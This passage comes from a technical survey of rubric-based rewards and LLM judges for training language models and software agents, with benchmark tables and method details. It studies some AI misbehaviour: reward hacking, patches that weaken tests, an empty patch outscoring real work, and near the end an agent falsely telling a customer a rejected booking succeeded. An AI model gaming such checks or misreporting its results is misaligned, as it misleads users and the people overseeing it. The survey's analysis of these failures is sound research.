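| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped the 7B judge by nearly five points but made almost no difference to the 14B judge. Training with the 7B judge also produced a better model than training with either of the two larger Qwen judges, which is hard to explain unless differences of a point or two are noise.

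Later results are less encouraging for small judges. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with much longer rubrics and tried four judges. The model scored 60.3% on HealthBench when trained with a 7B judge, 62.3% with a 30B judge, and just over 66% with judges of 120B and 235B. On 940 criteria, the judges' agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.58 for the 7B judge, 0.74 for the 30B judge, and between 0.74 and 0.80 for the larger two. The 30B judge agreed with people almost as well as the larger judges did, yet the model trained with it was clearly weaker. Agreement with people seems to be an imperfect guide to how well a judge will work in training.

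### RubricHub: criteria that separate good answers

RubricHub is a collection of about 110,000 prompts with automatically generated rubrics, covering medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Li and colleagues wanted criteria that could distinguish between good answers, because a model that already writes good answers can't learn from a rubric that gives them all full marks.

In GRPO, a criterion can affect the update only if some attempts meet it and others miss it. Suppose the four valuation attempts were scored on five equally weighted criteria. If the rubric's writer adds five easy criteria that every attempt meets, the scores rise from 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, but the advantages don't change. Adding criteria that no attempt meets would also leave the advantages unchanged. As the model improves, it starts to meet some criteria in every attempt,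 and those criteria stop affecting the update, which is one reason some researchers change the rubric during training.

Li and colleagues generate each rubric in three stages. In the first, a model drafts criteria using a sample answer and a list of principles, because criteria written from the question alone tend to be generic. In the second, a model merges drafts from several models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, into one rubric.

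The third stage, "difficulty evolution", makes the rubric more demanding. The researchers show a model two of the highest-scoring answers, ask what makes an answer exceptional rather than merely excellent, and add its observations to the rubric as criteria. In one example, a check that code is correct becomes a check that it handles an edge case within a given running time. The finished rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria, and even a 235B Qwen model scores only about 0.6 on them.

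In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues look for discriminating criteria by showing a model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and having it work out the rules and general principles that separate the two.

Li and colleagues measured what each stage contributes by training Qwen3-14B on the resulting rubrics and testing it on two medical benchmarks:

| How the rubric was made | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
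|---|---|---|
| One model, no special guidance | 60.9% | 71.7% |
| With principles and a sample answer | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| Merging drafts from several models | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| Adding difficulty evolution | 66.2% | 79.5% |

Every stage helped, but the simplest method already achieved most of the result. Before training, the model scored 22.8% on HealthBench.

The same caution applies to their comparison with *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained two models on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, one with the original rubrics and the other with newly generated ones. The first scored 47.7% on HealthBench and the second scored 62.1%. The new rubrics are longer and came from much stronger models than o3-mini and GPT-4o, so the three stages may not account for all of the improvement.

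Penalties again did not help. When Li and colleagues included penalties for pitfalls, the HealthBench score fell from 66.2% to 63.2%. They attribute the drop to judges being unreliable on negative criteria, so they train only on criteria that give credit.

Li and colleagues gave their best medical model a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the rubric training. GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest rubric score if that score was above 0.6. The model reached 69.3% on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2%. But HealthBench uses the same kind of criteria as the training, and a reward based only on what an answer should include may favour long answers, as HealthBench itself does, so the higher score doesn't make it a better medical model than GPT-5 in general. A separate model trained for science scored 58.5% on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond,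 against 85.7% for GPT-5.

### A small training test with Autorubric

Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow detailed instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. They had 402 prompts, each with an expert-written rubric of about seven criteria, and held back 81 of the prompts for validation. Judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The average answer length fell 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, so the model didn't raise its score by writing more. However, answer length went up and down during training without a clear trend, so the rubric reward may not have caused the drop.

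The gain in the score is uncertain too. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the model on the same 81 prompts every five steps and reported the best of the ten results, so some of the improvement could be luck. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. The largest improvements were in style, phrasing and format, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

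### From single answers to agents

Almost all of these results concern single answers. Gunjal and colleagues list tasks with tools and multiple steps as future work, and Li and colleagues describe long agent tasks as unexplored. Each prompt in the Autorubric training test called for one reply. Bansal and colleagues call their query rewriter an agent, but it makes only one decision, and the search system around it stays fixed.

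The forecasting and BankerToolBench experiments trained agents on rubric scores, as does *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), whose agents search for information and write research reports. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the reward combines the weighted average of these scores with smaller rewards for format, citations and use of the search tools. *Dr.Credit* (2026) also starts from the weighted average of the rubric scores for a research agent's final answer.

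The weakness of a single score is more serious for agents because a run can include dozens of searches and calculations, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. If an agent finds the right source and then misreads it, training discourages the good search along with the misreading. *Dr.Credit* is an attempt to assign credit to the separate steps.

The judge's reasons for each verdict contain more information than the score, and researchers can use them to improve a model's output without changing its weights. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch had Llama 3.1 8B review ten scientific papers and graded the reviews on ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47. A second model then rewrote the instruction once, using the failed criteria and the judge's comments, and the score rose to 0.85. An expert's instruction scored 0.82, but ten papers are too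 few to clearly separate the two. When a different judge graded new reviews, the rewritten instruction scored 0.74 and the expert's 0.78.

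## Agentic Rubrics: criteria for code written after reading the repository

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores patches (proposed code changes) just by reading them. The paper compares these scores with what happens when the code runs, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The team works at Scale AI, and Gunjal also led *Rubrics as Rewards*.

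Neither the coding agent nor the rubric's writer sees the tests that decide whether a patch passes. A rubric that could replace such tests would be useful because running tests requires a working environment for every project, and many real tasks have no suitable tests.

### Writing and applying the rubric

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rubric. It gets the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, and has 30 turns to search the files, read the code around the bug and draft its criteria. It can read the project's existing tests but not the version history, which could reveal the real fix. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have) and belongs to one of four axes.

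The judge, GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, then reads the issue, the patch and the rubric, and the score is the usual weighted share of criteria met. The judge doesn't run the code, and it isn't shown the coding agent's reasoning because earlier work found that such reasoning can sway a judge. The rubric covers only the finished patch, unlike other rubrics for software work that score the steps an agent takes.

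### An example from a plotting library

One task concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Placing a small plot inside a larger one and saving the figure with tight cropping could crash the program. The code that positions the inset had no renderer (the component that draws the figure) and failed while looking for one. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 22 criteria for this task, including these:

| Axis | Criteria | Example, paraphrased |
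|---|---|---|
| Scope of the change | 6 | Leaves the parent class in another file alone |
| Match to the request | 5 | Works when the user saves with tight cropping |
| Integrity | 5 | Doesn't weaken or skip existing tests of inset plots |
| Expected runtime behavior | 6 | Keeps the inset at the correct position and size |

Qwen3-32B, a small open model, wrote a patch that returns a size of zero for the inset whenever the renderer is missing. The patch stops the crash and passes the hidden tests. But the layout code now ignores the inset, so the saved figure no longer shows it in the right place. The patch got a low rubric score, and Raghavendra and colleagues say the criteria on position, size settings and tight cropping caught what the tests missed.

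The same rubric also has a serious flaw. Three of its criteria, two on scope and one on runtime behavior, require the patch to store the parent figure in a particular attribute before the code measures the inset. A developer could also stop the crash by getting a renderer from the parent figure and passing it in directly, but that patch would probably fail all three criteria.

### Choosing the best of 16 attempts

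In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B each wrote 16 patches per task. The researchers kept the patch with the highest rubric score and checked whether it passed the hidden tests. They also tested four other ways of choosing a patch. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 33.2 | 47.6 |
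| Sonnet 4.5 writes tests and runs them on each patch | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 writes its own fix, and a judge compares each patch with it | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5 rates each patch from the issue alone | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric | **40.6** | **54.2** |
| Perfect choice, using the hidden tests | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubric closes 62% of the gap between random and perfect selection for Qwen3-32B, and 56% for Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5's plain rating closes 50% and 41%, respectively. The rubric leads by 18 to 20 tasks out of 500. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and Raghavendra and colleagues don't report a test of the difference, so the lead is likely but not certain.

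Surprisingly, reading the code worked better than running it. The tests that Sonnet 4.5 wrote had to run without errors and separate good patches from bad ones, and Raghavendra and colleagues think these requirements made the tests brittle. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches cost $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for the tests. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

One limitation is that the rubric's writer was much better at coding than the agents being graded. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best models of the time solved 75% to 81% of these tasks. Anyone who can afford such a model could ask it for the fix. It would be more useful to know whether a rubric can sort the work of agents about as capable as its writer.

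*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the company Faros AI, applied a modified version of the method to 7,291 patches that 15 coding systems had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard. For the weakest system, passing patches scored 0.48 higher on average than failing ones. For the strongest, which used Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was only 0.06. Faulty tests may partly explain the smaller difference, since a strong agent's remaining failures are more likely to be on tasks where the tests reject correct work. Still, it suggests that the selection results may not carry over to better agents.

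### Comparing the scores with the hidden tests

Raghavendra and colleagues also used ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores separate passing patches from failing ones. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.7, and two failing ones score 0.8 and 0.4. The passing patch scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

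The rubric scores reached 0.886 on Qwen3-32B's patches. This figure seems to pool all the tasks, so it includes comparisons between a passing patch for one task and a failing patch for another. Only comparisons within a task matter when choosing among attempts at it. Gerek and colleagues calculated the same measure for each of the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, and it averaged 0.826. The scores ordered the patches perfectly on 27% of those tasks but did no better than chance on 9%. Their patches, models and instructions were different, so pooling may not explain the lower figure.

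Integrity is the least useful of the four axes for telling whether a patch works, because an honest but unsuccessful attempt rarely weakens the tests. Failing patches tend to lose points for missing the request, changing too much or having runtime problems, but most still score well on integrity. In the follow-up, integrity scores alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.58, against 0.76 to 0.77 for each of the other axes.

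Correct code often doesn't get a full score. The human-written fixes that the projects merged averaged 0.82 on the rubrics written by Sonnet 4.5. In the follow-up, they averaged 0.81, with 12% meeting every criterion and 9% scoring below 0.5. The fixes scored lowest on criteria about the scope of the change.

### When the rubric rejects a patch that passed the tests

On a subset of 100 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. They had GPT-5 decide whether each failed criterion was a useful objection, given the issue, the human fix and the tests. It labelled 54% of them useful. The most common useful objections were that the patch missed the root cause (17.5%) or didn't handle important edge cases (15.1%). The 46% labelled not useful included criteria that demanded one particular fix, repeated another criterion or contradicted the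 issue.

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion in Raghavendra and colleagues' post *Agentic Rubrics* (2026) that when rubrics disagree with the tests, "they're often right". The 54% is a share of criteria, not patches, and a rejected patch can fail criteria of both kinds. GPT-5 had also made the original verdicts, although with less reasoning, so it was partly checking its own work. The paper doesn't report a human check of the labels.

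Overly strict tests affect this comparison too. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or issue description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails immediately. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but has since estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

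Gerek and colleagues describe a case where the rubric was fairer than the tests. A date field in the web framework Django crashed when a user entered an enormous year. Thirteen of the 15 systems extended the existing error handling to cover this, and nine of those patches got a perfect rubric score. All the patches failed because the tests required the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't specify.

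In other cases the judge was clearly wrong. Four systems submitted the same patch, a one-line change to a Django setting, but the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Another patch scored 0.94 even though it contained a stray line that stopped the program from loading. A basic syntax check would have caught the error without running the code.

### Criteria that demand one particular fix

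The Matplotlib rubric allows only one solution because Raghavendra and colleagues told the agent to avoid generic criteria and tie each one to exact files and names in the code. This makes the criteria easier to judge. When GPT-5 judged 100 of Sonnet 4.5's criteria five times each, its verdict changed on only 2% of them.

But a precise criterion can easily become too narrow. For a parser bug, one criterion written without access to the repository was that the patch should target the code that handles relational operators, such as "less than". With access, the criterion was that the patch should add a method called `visit_Compare` to a named class. The second criterion leaves the judge much less to interpret, but it could penalize a correct fix that works differently. Another rubric restricts the change to lines 1218–1230 of one file.

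Gerek and colleagues tried to prevent this. Their instructions require criteria that any correct solution could meet, discourage naming a specific location unless the issue names it, and give checks for new tests or documentation the lowest weight. They refined these instructions with an automated search that used test results as feedback. Even so, passing patches that resembled the human fix averaged 0.87, and other passing patches 0.78. The gap was widest on the scope axis.

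Part of the problem may be that a model writing a rubric is describing a human fix it remembers from training. The fixes are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of them. Hiding the version history doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers, and Gerek and colleagues say their tests can't rule out that this happened.

### Repository access and the choice of models

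To test whether reading the repository helps, Raghavendra and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics from the issue alone. The share of tasks solved fell by 4.0 points to 36.6% for Qwen3-32B's patches, and by 1.4 points to 52.8% for Qwen3-Coder's. The first result is slightly below that of GPT-5's plain rating, and the second is still above it. Repository access probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Sonnet's memory of the fixes can't explain the benefit alone, because the same model wrote both sets of rubrics, though seeing the code could make a fix easier to recall.

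The choice of rubric writer made a bigger difference. When rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro were used to choose among Qwen3-Coder's patches, about 54% of tasks were solved. The rate was about 45% with rubrics by Qwen3-Coder itself and about 43% with those by Qwen3-32B, compared with 39.6% for a random choice. Qwen3-32B failed to produce a valid rubric for a quarter of the tasks, but this explains little of the gap between its rubrics and those of the top three models. If patches for those tasks were picked at random, the solve rate on the remaining tasks would still be only about 44%.

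Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that stronger models write better rubrics partly because they include more criteria. Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 20 per task, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote far fewer and did just as well, so the number of criteria can't fully explain the difference. Smaller models can also learn to write good rubrics. After fine-tuning on 2,000 of Sonnet 4.5's rubric-writing runs, Qwen3-32B wrote rubrics that led to better patch selection than a version of the same model trained to classify patches directly.

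The model that judged the patches mattered less than the model that wrote the rubrics. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge lowered the result from 54.2% to 52.6%, and giving GPT-5 its highest reasoning setting raised it to 55.0%. Gerek and colleagues also found that when the same model wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by 0.11 on average. Scores varied about four times as much across new rubrics as they did when the judge scored again with the same rubric.

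### Why good selection may not mean good training

Raghavendra and colleagues suggest using the rubric scores as rewards but didn't train a coding agent on them. They leave three problems for future work: reward hacking, changes in the agent's behavior during training, and assigning credit to individual steps. Their 16 patches came from agents that had never been rewarded for high scores from this judge, so the results don't show how reliable the scores would be during training.

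*SWE-RM* (2025), a study of models that score coding agents' work without running it, reports that two such models with almost the same selection results can lead to very different results in training. The study therefore also measures calibration, which is whether patches with a predicted 80% chance of passing really pass about 80% of the time. Gerek and colleagues stress that a rubric score of 0.8 is not a probability of passing the tests, and that they validated only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. The order is enough for selection, but GRPO also uses the distances to set how strongly to reinforce each attempt.

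The mix of criteria could also cause problems. About ten of the 22 in the Matplotlib rubric ask only that the patch leave something unchanged, such as existing tests or a public function, so an empty patch would meet all of them. This hardly matters when at least one attempt fixes the bug, because that attempt should score higher. But on a task that is too hard for the agent, an empty patch could outscore a serious attempt that makes some progress but edits a file it should have left alone. Training would then reward the agent for not trying.

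## DRACO and SWE-TRACE: scoring how an agent worked

A coding agent may take a hundred steps to produce a patch, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. The credit assignment problem is working out which steps helped.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured this problem in mathematics by having a language model check every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, each about five steps long. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in the other solutions, 49.9% of the steps were right. A single score for the whole solution rewards those wrong steps and penalizes those right ones.

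SWE-TRACE and DRACO use process criteria, which describe how the agent worked. SWE-TRACE gives each run one score, while DRACO also divides the credit among its steps.

### SWE-TRACE: ranking the runs that failed

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents at the phone maker vivo. A model writes a rubric for each software issue, with criteria for which files and functions the agent should find, what kind of edit it should make, and how many steps it should need. The rubric also covers whether the agent moves sensibly from finding the fault to editing and validating the code, without repeating useless tests.

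A second model reads the finished run and scores it from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The weighted sum is the process score, s. The reward combines it with the result of the software tests:

R = (1 − γ) · s if the tests fail

R = γ + (1 − γ) · s if the tests pass

The constant γ lies between 0.5 and 1. With an illustrative γ of 0.7, four invented runs would get these rewards:

| Run | Tests | s | Reward |
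|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the right function but misses an edge case | fail | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Edits the wrong file and keeps rerunning one test | fail | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Finds a working fix after a long detour | pass | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Goes straight to a working fix | pass | 0.8 | 0.94 |

An outcome check would give both of the first two runs a 0. The formula gives the near miss a higher score, but any passing run still scores at least 2γ − 1 higher than any failing run, or 0.4 in this example.

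This margin matters only when a group contains both passing and failing runs. If a group contained only the two failed runs, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1 for any value of γ, because it divides by the standard deviation. So when every attempt at a task fails, the training signal comes entirely from the process score, and it can be as strong as the signal from a real pass or fail.

Han and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of issues solved. Both kinds of reinforcement learning start from the model in the first row.

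| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating shortened successful runs | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| Then rewarding test results only | 36.2 | 61.1 |
| Then rewarding test results and process | 38.9 | 63.5 |

Adding the process score to test results raised the two models' scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points, and the agents used about 10% fewer tokens. Each gain is only 12 to 14 issues out of 500, so it could partly be chance, although both models improved. The smaller model got slightly worse when trained on test results alone, so with the process score it ended only 1.1 points above its starting point.

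The scoring model was more useful for choosing steps while the agent worked. The agent proposed several actions, and the scoring model picked the most promising one before any of them ran. This raised the 30B model's result from 63.5% to 71.2% and took 36.5 minutes per issue. Running several complete attempts and choosing among them reached 69.9% and took 63.8 minutes.

### Choosing good steps for fine-tuning

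*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) used similar selection to build training data. At each step, a coding agent proposed three or five actions, and a judge scored them on four equally weighted criteria: following a recommended workflow, gaining information, making strategic progress and avoiding errors. The agent carried out the highest-scoring one. In another version, the judge compared segments of five or seven steps along with their results.

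The researchers kept only runs that passed the tests, so the rubric supplemented the outcome check. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| How the training runs were selected | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% |
| Tests, and the judge chose among 3 actions | 39.3% |
| Tests, and the judge chose among 5 actions | 42.6% |
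| Tests, and the judge chose among 3 five-step segments | 40.5% |

The model trained with five candidate actions also needed fewer turns than the one trained on test selection alone (32.0 versus 35.2). It made avoidable errors, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, in 27.8% of its runs, compared with 32.7% for the other model.

The judge could solve only 43% of the issues itself, yet it also raised a stronger agent's score from 48.0% to 50.6%. With test selection alone, that agent scored 46.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to be good at checking work but doesn't need to be good at doing it. But their judge could see the correct patch. A judge without the patch might be much less helpful, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the criteria rather than from the patch.

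### How DRACO writes and applies its criteria

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained agents without any outcome check. The training tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps, including Spotify and Venmo, in which an agent writes code to run errands for a user. AppWorld has tests for every task, but the researchers used them only to evaluate the trained agents.

The agent makes six attempts at each task. GPT-5.4 drafts criteria from the task description, then reads each attempt and adds criteria for what went wrong. It merges the drafts into one list for all six attempts. After scoring, the program drops any criterion that no attempt failed, since such a criterion can't separate good attempts from bad ones. One task is to follow every artist with an indie song in the user's playlists. Its criteria include checks that the agent uses only the user's own playlists and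 removes duplicate artists.

The same process runs again whenever the task comes up, so the criteria change as the agent improves. About 84% of the distinct criteria apply to only one task.

GPT-5.4 is also the judge. It first looks for relevant moments in the trajectory and cites them as evidence, then marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable. In a separate call, it gets the numbered steps and its earlier verdicts, and names the steps that caused each verdict. A step counts as a cause if removing or changing it would have changed the verdict. The judge must cite at least one step for every pass or fail. If the agent failed to do something, the judge cites the moment when the agent should have acted.

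With p criteria passed and f failed, the run's score is

R = (p − f) / (p + f)

so it ranges from −1 to 1.

### Why an untested criterion scores 0

Some criteria apply only in certain situations. For example, a criterion might require the agent to read every page of a long list. A run that never opens a long list neither follows nor breaks this rule.

The judge must give such a criterion 0, which leaves it out of both p and f. Suppose a run passes two other criteria and fails three, for a score of −0.2. Counting the untested criterion as a pass would raise the score to 0. Training could then favour runs that avoid difficult situations, for example by stopping early. Counting the criterion as a failure would unfairly penalise an agent that had no reason to open a long list.

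The judge could also use "not applicable" to excuse work the agent should have done, so the prompt tells it to choose "fail" when it is unsure between the two. A small loophole remains, because a run to which no criterion applies scores 0, which is better than the −0.2 of a run that tried and failed three of five criteria. This should be rare, because only 1.9% of DRACO's verdicts are "not applicable", compared with 10.7% when the researchers used one fixed list of 21 criteria for all tasks.

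### From verdicts to credit for each step

GRPO first turns the six scores into advantages. DRACO then divides each run's advantage among its steps. A step's quality, Q, is the fraction of the criteria citing it that passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps.

If the run did better than the group average, each step's weight w is Q, so good steps get most of the encouragement. If the run did worse, w is 1 − Q, so bad steps get most of the discouragement. Each token in step j then gets the advantage

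a = A · N · w / (n · Σw)

where A is the run's advantage, N is the number of tokens in all the steps, n is the number in step j, and Σw is the sum of the weights. Dividing by n means that an agent can't earn more credit for a step by making it longer. The total credit for the run stays the same as in GRPO.

Gandhi and colleagues give an example from training of a seven-step run judged on five criteria. The run passed two and failed three, but still scored above its group's average.

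| Step | Passed criteria citing it | Failed criteria citing it | Quality | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 14% |

Steps 4 and 6 mostly failed, but training still makes them more likely, though by less than the other steps. The method never changes the sign of a run's advantage, so it can't discourage a mistake in a better-than-average run. At most, it can give that step no credit.

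The evidence for individual steps is also thin, since the median step is cited by just one criterion. Steps 1 and 2, for example, get the most credit because of a single broad criterion that cites all of the first six steps.

### What DRACO gained without an outcome check

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 AppWorld tasks. They tested it on 168 similar tasks, on 417 harder ones with unfamiliar apps, and on banking customer service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The table shows average success rates.

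| Training reward | AppWorld, similar | AppWorld, harder | τ-bench banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| AppWorld's tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed criteria | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed criteria, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Changing criteria | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Changing criteria, step credit (DRACO) | **85.3** | **61.5** | **20.4** |

On the similar tasks, training with DRACO beat training on AppWorld's own tests by 5.3 points, even though those tests define success in the evaluation. A likely reason is that pass-or-fail rewards give GRPO no learning signal when all six attempts at a task get the same result. Even training on the fixed criteria worked about as well as training on the tests.

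Not all of the improvement came from the content of the criteria. A model trained on random rewards scored 74.0% on the similar tasks, 4.6 points above the untrained model, although the untrained model's score varied a lot between evaluation runs.

Step credit added 3.2 points with the changing criteria but only 0.8 with the fixed ones. The agent soon passed about 95% of the fixed criteria, and when all the verdicts on a run agree, they can't show which steps were better. By the last quarter of training, all the verdicts agreed in 92% of runs with fixed criteria and 57% with DRACO. Even in those runs, the method gives long and short steps equal total credit, which GRPO does not. The small gain with fixed criteria suggests that this equal weighting isn't what made DRACO work.

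On the harder tasks, DRACO beat the simplest rubric method by just one point. The researchers evaluated several checkpoints of each model but did not repeat the training, so the ranking of the four rubric methods is uncertain.

The comparison with outcome rewards also depends on how training uses the outcomes. On the older Qwen2.5-32B, DRACO raised success on the similar tasks from 35.7% to 62.9%. SALT, which uses true outcomes and assigns credit to steps, had reached 66.2%, so it still makes sense to use reliable outcomes when they are available.

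### Letting the outcome set the direction

*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method called TASPO. In TASPO, the outcome determines whether training encourages or discourages a run, and process information only changes how much each action contributes.

This information comes from successful attempts at the same task rather than from a rubric. A model extracts advice from those attempts and checks which parts apply to the run in question. The method then measures how much more likely each action becomes when the agent's model can read the advice. Actions that the advice supports get more credit in a successful run and less blame in a failed one.

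TASPO multiplies the run's advantage by a weight for each action. The weights are positive, stay within a fixed range and average 1. In a successful run with four actions, they might be 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Bad advice could move credit to the wrong action, but it couldn't turn a failed run into a rewarded one.

Yang and colleagues compared ways of using the advice on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation. Training on outcomes alone reached 75.0%. Adding a separate goal to imitate the advised behaviour raised this to 81.7%, and using the advice to reweight the outcome credit raised it to 87.9%.

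Xie and colleagues add a rubric score for each step to the outcome advantage instead of multiplying. This can reward a correct step in a solution with the wrong answer, which TASPO's weights can't do. But it can also reward a bad step if the judge makes a mistake. Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method, compared with 69.0% with one rubric score for the whole solution.

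### How consistent the judgments are

Gandhi and colleagues checked DRACO's verdicts against a second model, but not against humans. The agent's own model re-judged 60,689 of the cases GPT-5.4 had judged, and the two agreed 89.4% of the time. A judge that always answered "pass" would have agreed 72.0% of the time. The published counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.7.

The agent's model was much more lenient than GPT-5.4. It failed only 1.3% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had passed, but passed 30.4% of those that GPT-5.4 had failed. The second share grew from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last.

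In another training run, the agent's model judged its own attempts, and a criterion passed only if three separate verdicts agreed. The agent succeeded on 81.1% of the similar AppWorld tasks, four points below DRACO with GPT-5.4 but slightly above training on the tests. Judging cost $316 instead of $1,607.

Writing the criteria is less consistent than applying them. When GPT-5.4 wrote one set of criteria after reading each of two attempts at the same task, only 43% of the criteria in one set had a match in the other. Some of this variation is useful, because different attempts go wrong in different ways.

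The step citations are the least tested part of DRACO. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better results don't prove that the credit went to the right steps. Their experiments remove step credit but don't scramble the citations. If DRACO worked equally well with scrambled citations, its gains could not depend on finding the right steps.

### Do process criteria punish unusual solutions?

An agent can lose points for solving a problem in a way the rubric's writer didn't expect. The workflow in Huang and colleagues' rubric has seven stages, including running the existing tests and writing a script that reproduces the bug. An agent that spots an obvious typo and fixes it immediately would lose points for skipping those stages. Since the judge compares actions with the real patch, it may also treat the first steps towards a different fix as a detour.

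SWE-TRACE has a similar problem because its criteria name the expected files and functions. The formula gives an unusual run that passes the tests a higher reward than any failing run, but this doesn't help when the whole group passes. Suppose three passing runs have a process score of 0.8 and a fourth, which took an unusual route, has 0.2. With γ at 0.7, their rewards are 0.94 and 0.76, and the fourth run's advantage is −1.73, so training would strongly discourage a solution that works.

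DRACO offers more protection because its prompts prioritise criteria about results and allow criteria about behaviour only if they help predict success. The judge can also mark a criterion "not applicable" if it covers a situation that the agent's route avoided. However, the judge must fail a criterion if it finds no evidence that the agent met it, so an agent that safely skips a usual step could still lose points.

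The prompt in Yang and colleagues' method addresses the objection by asking for valid alternative paths and warning against turning one successful run into "a single mandatory plan". On ALFWorld, the success rate was 86.3% with advice that the model had generalized and matched to each run, and 79.2% when the advice was a random successful run. This suggests that holding an agent to another run's route lowers its success rate, although the two kinds of advice differ in both their wording and how well they fit the run.

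Step-by-step comparison can create the same problem in mathematics. Xie and colleagues compare the third step of one solution with the third step of the others, even if the solutions take different approaches. Their rubrics partly compensate by giving bonus points for alternative solutions.

DRACO's results don't show whether training narrowed the agent's range of solutions. The share of similar AppWorld tasks it solved in all three attempts rose by 25.2 points, but the share it solved at least once rose by only 3.9. Training mostly made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The agent may have settled on familiar routes, or it may just have made fewer mistakes on every route. A more direct test would compare the process scores of runs that solved the same task in different ways, as Gerek and colleagues did with finished patches.

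## Reward-free judging: what a judge misses when it cannot see the outcome

Checking an agent's result in a live system can be slow, expensive or harmful, for example if the check would place a real order. In such cases, a judge has to decide from the trajectory alone whether the run succeeded. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues call this reward-free evaluation and study how to write rubrics for it in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (August 2026).

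They worry most about over-crediting, which means passing a run that failed. In one of their examples, an airline's booking system rejected a reservation because the payment amount didn't add up, and the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. A judge with a generic rubric passed the run.

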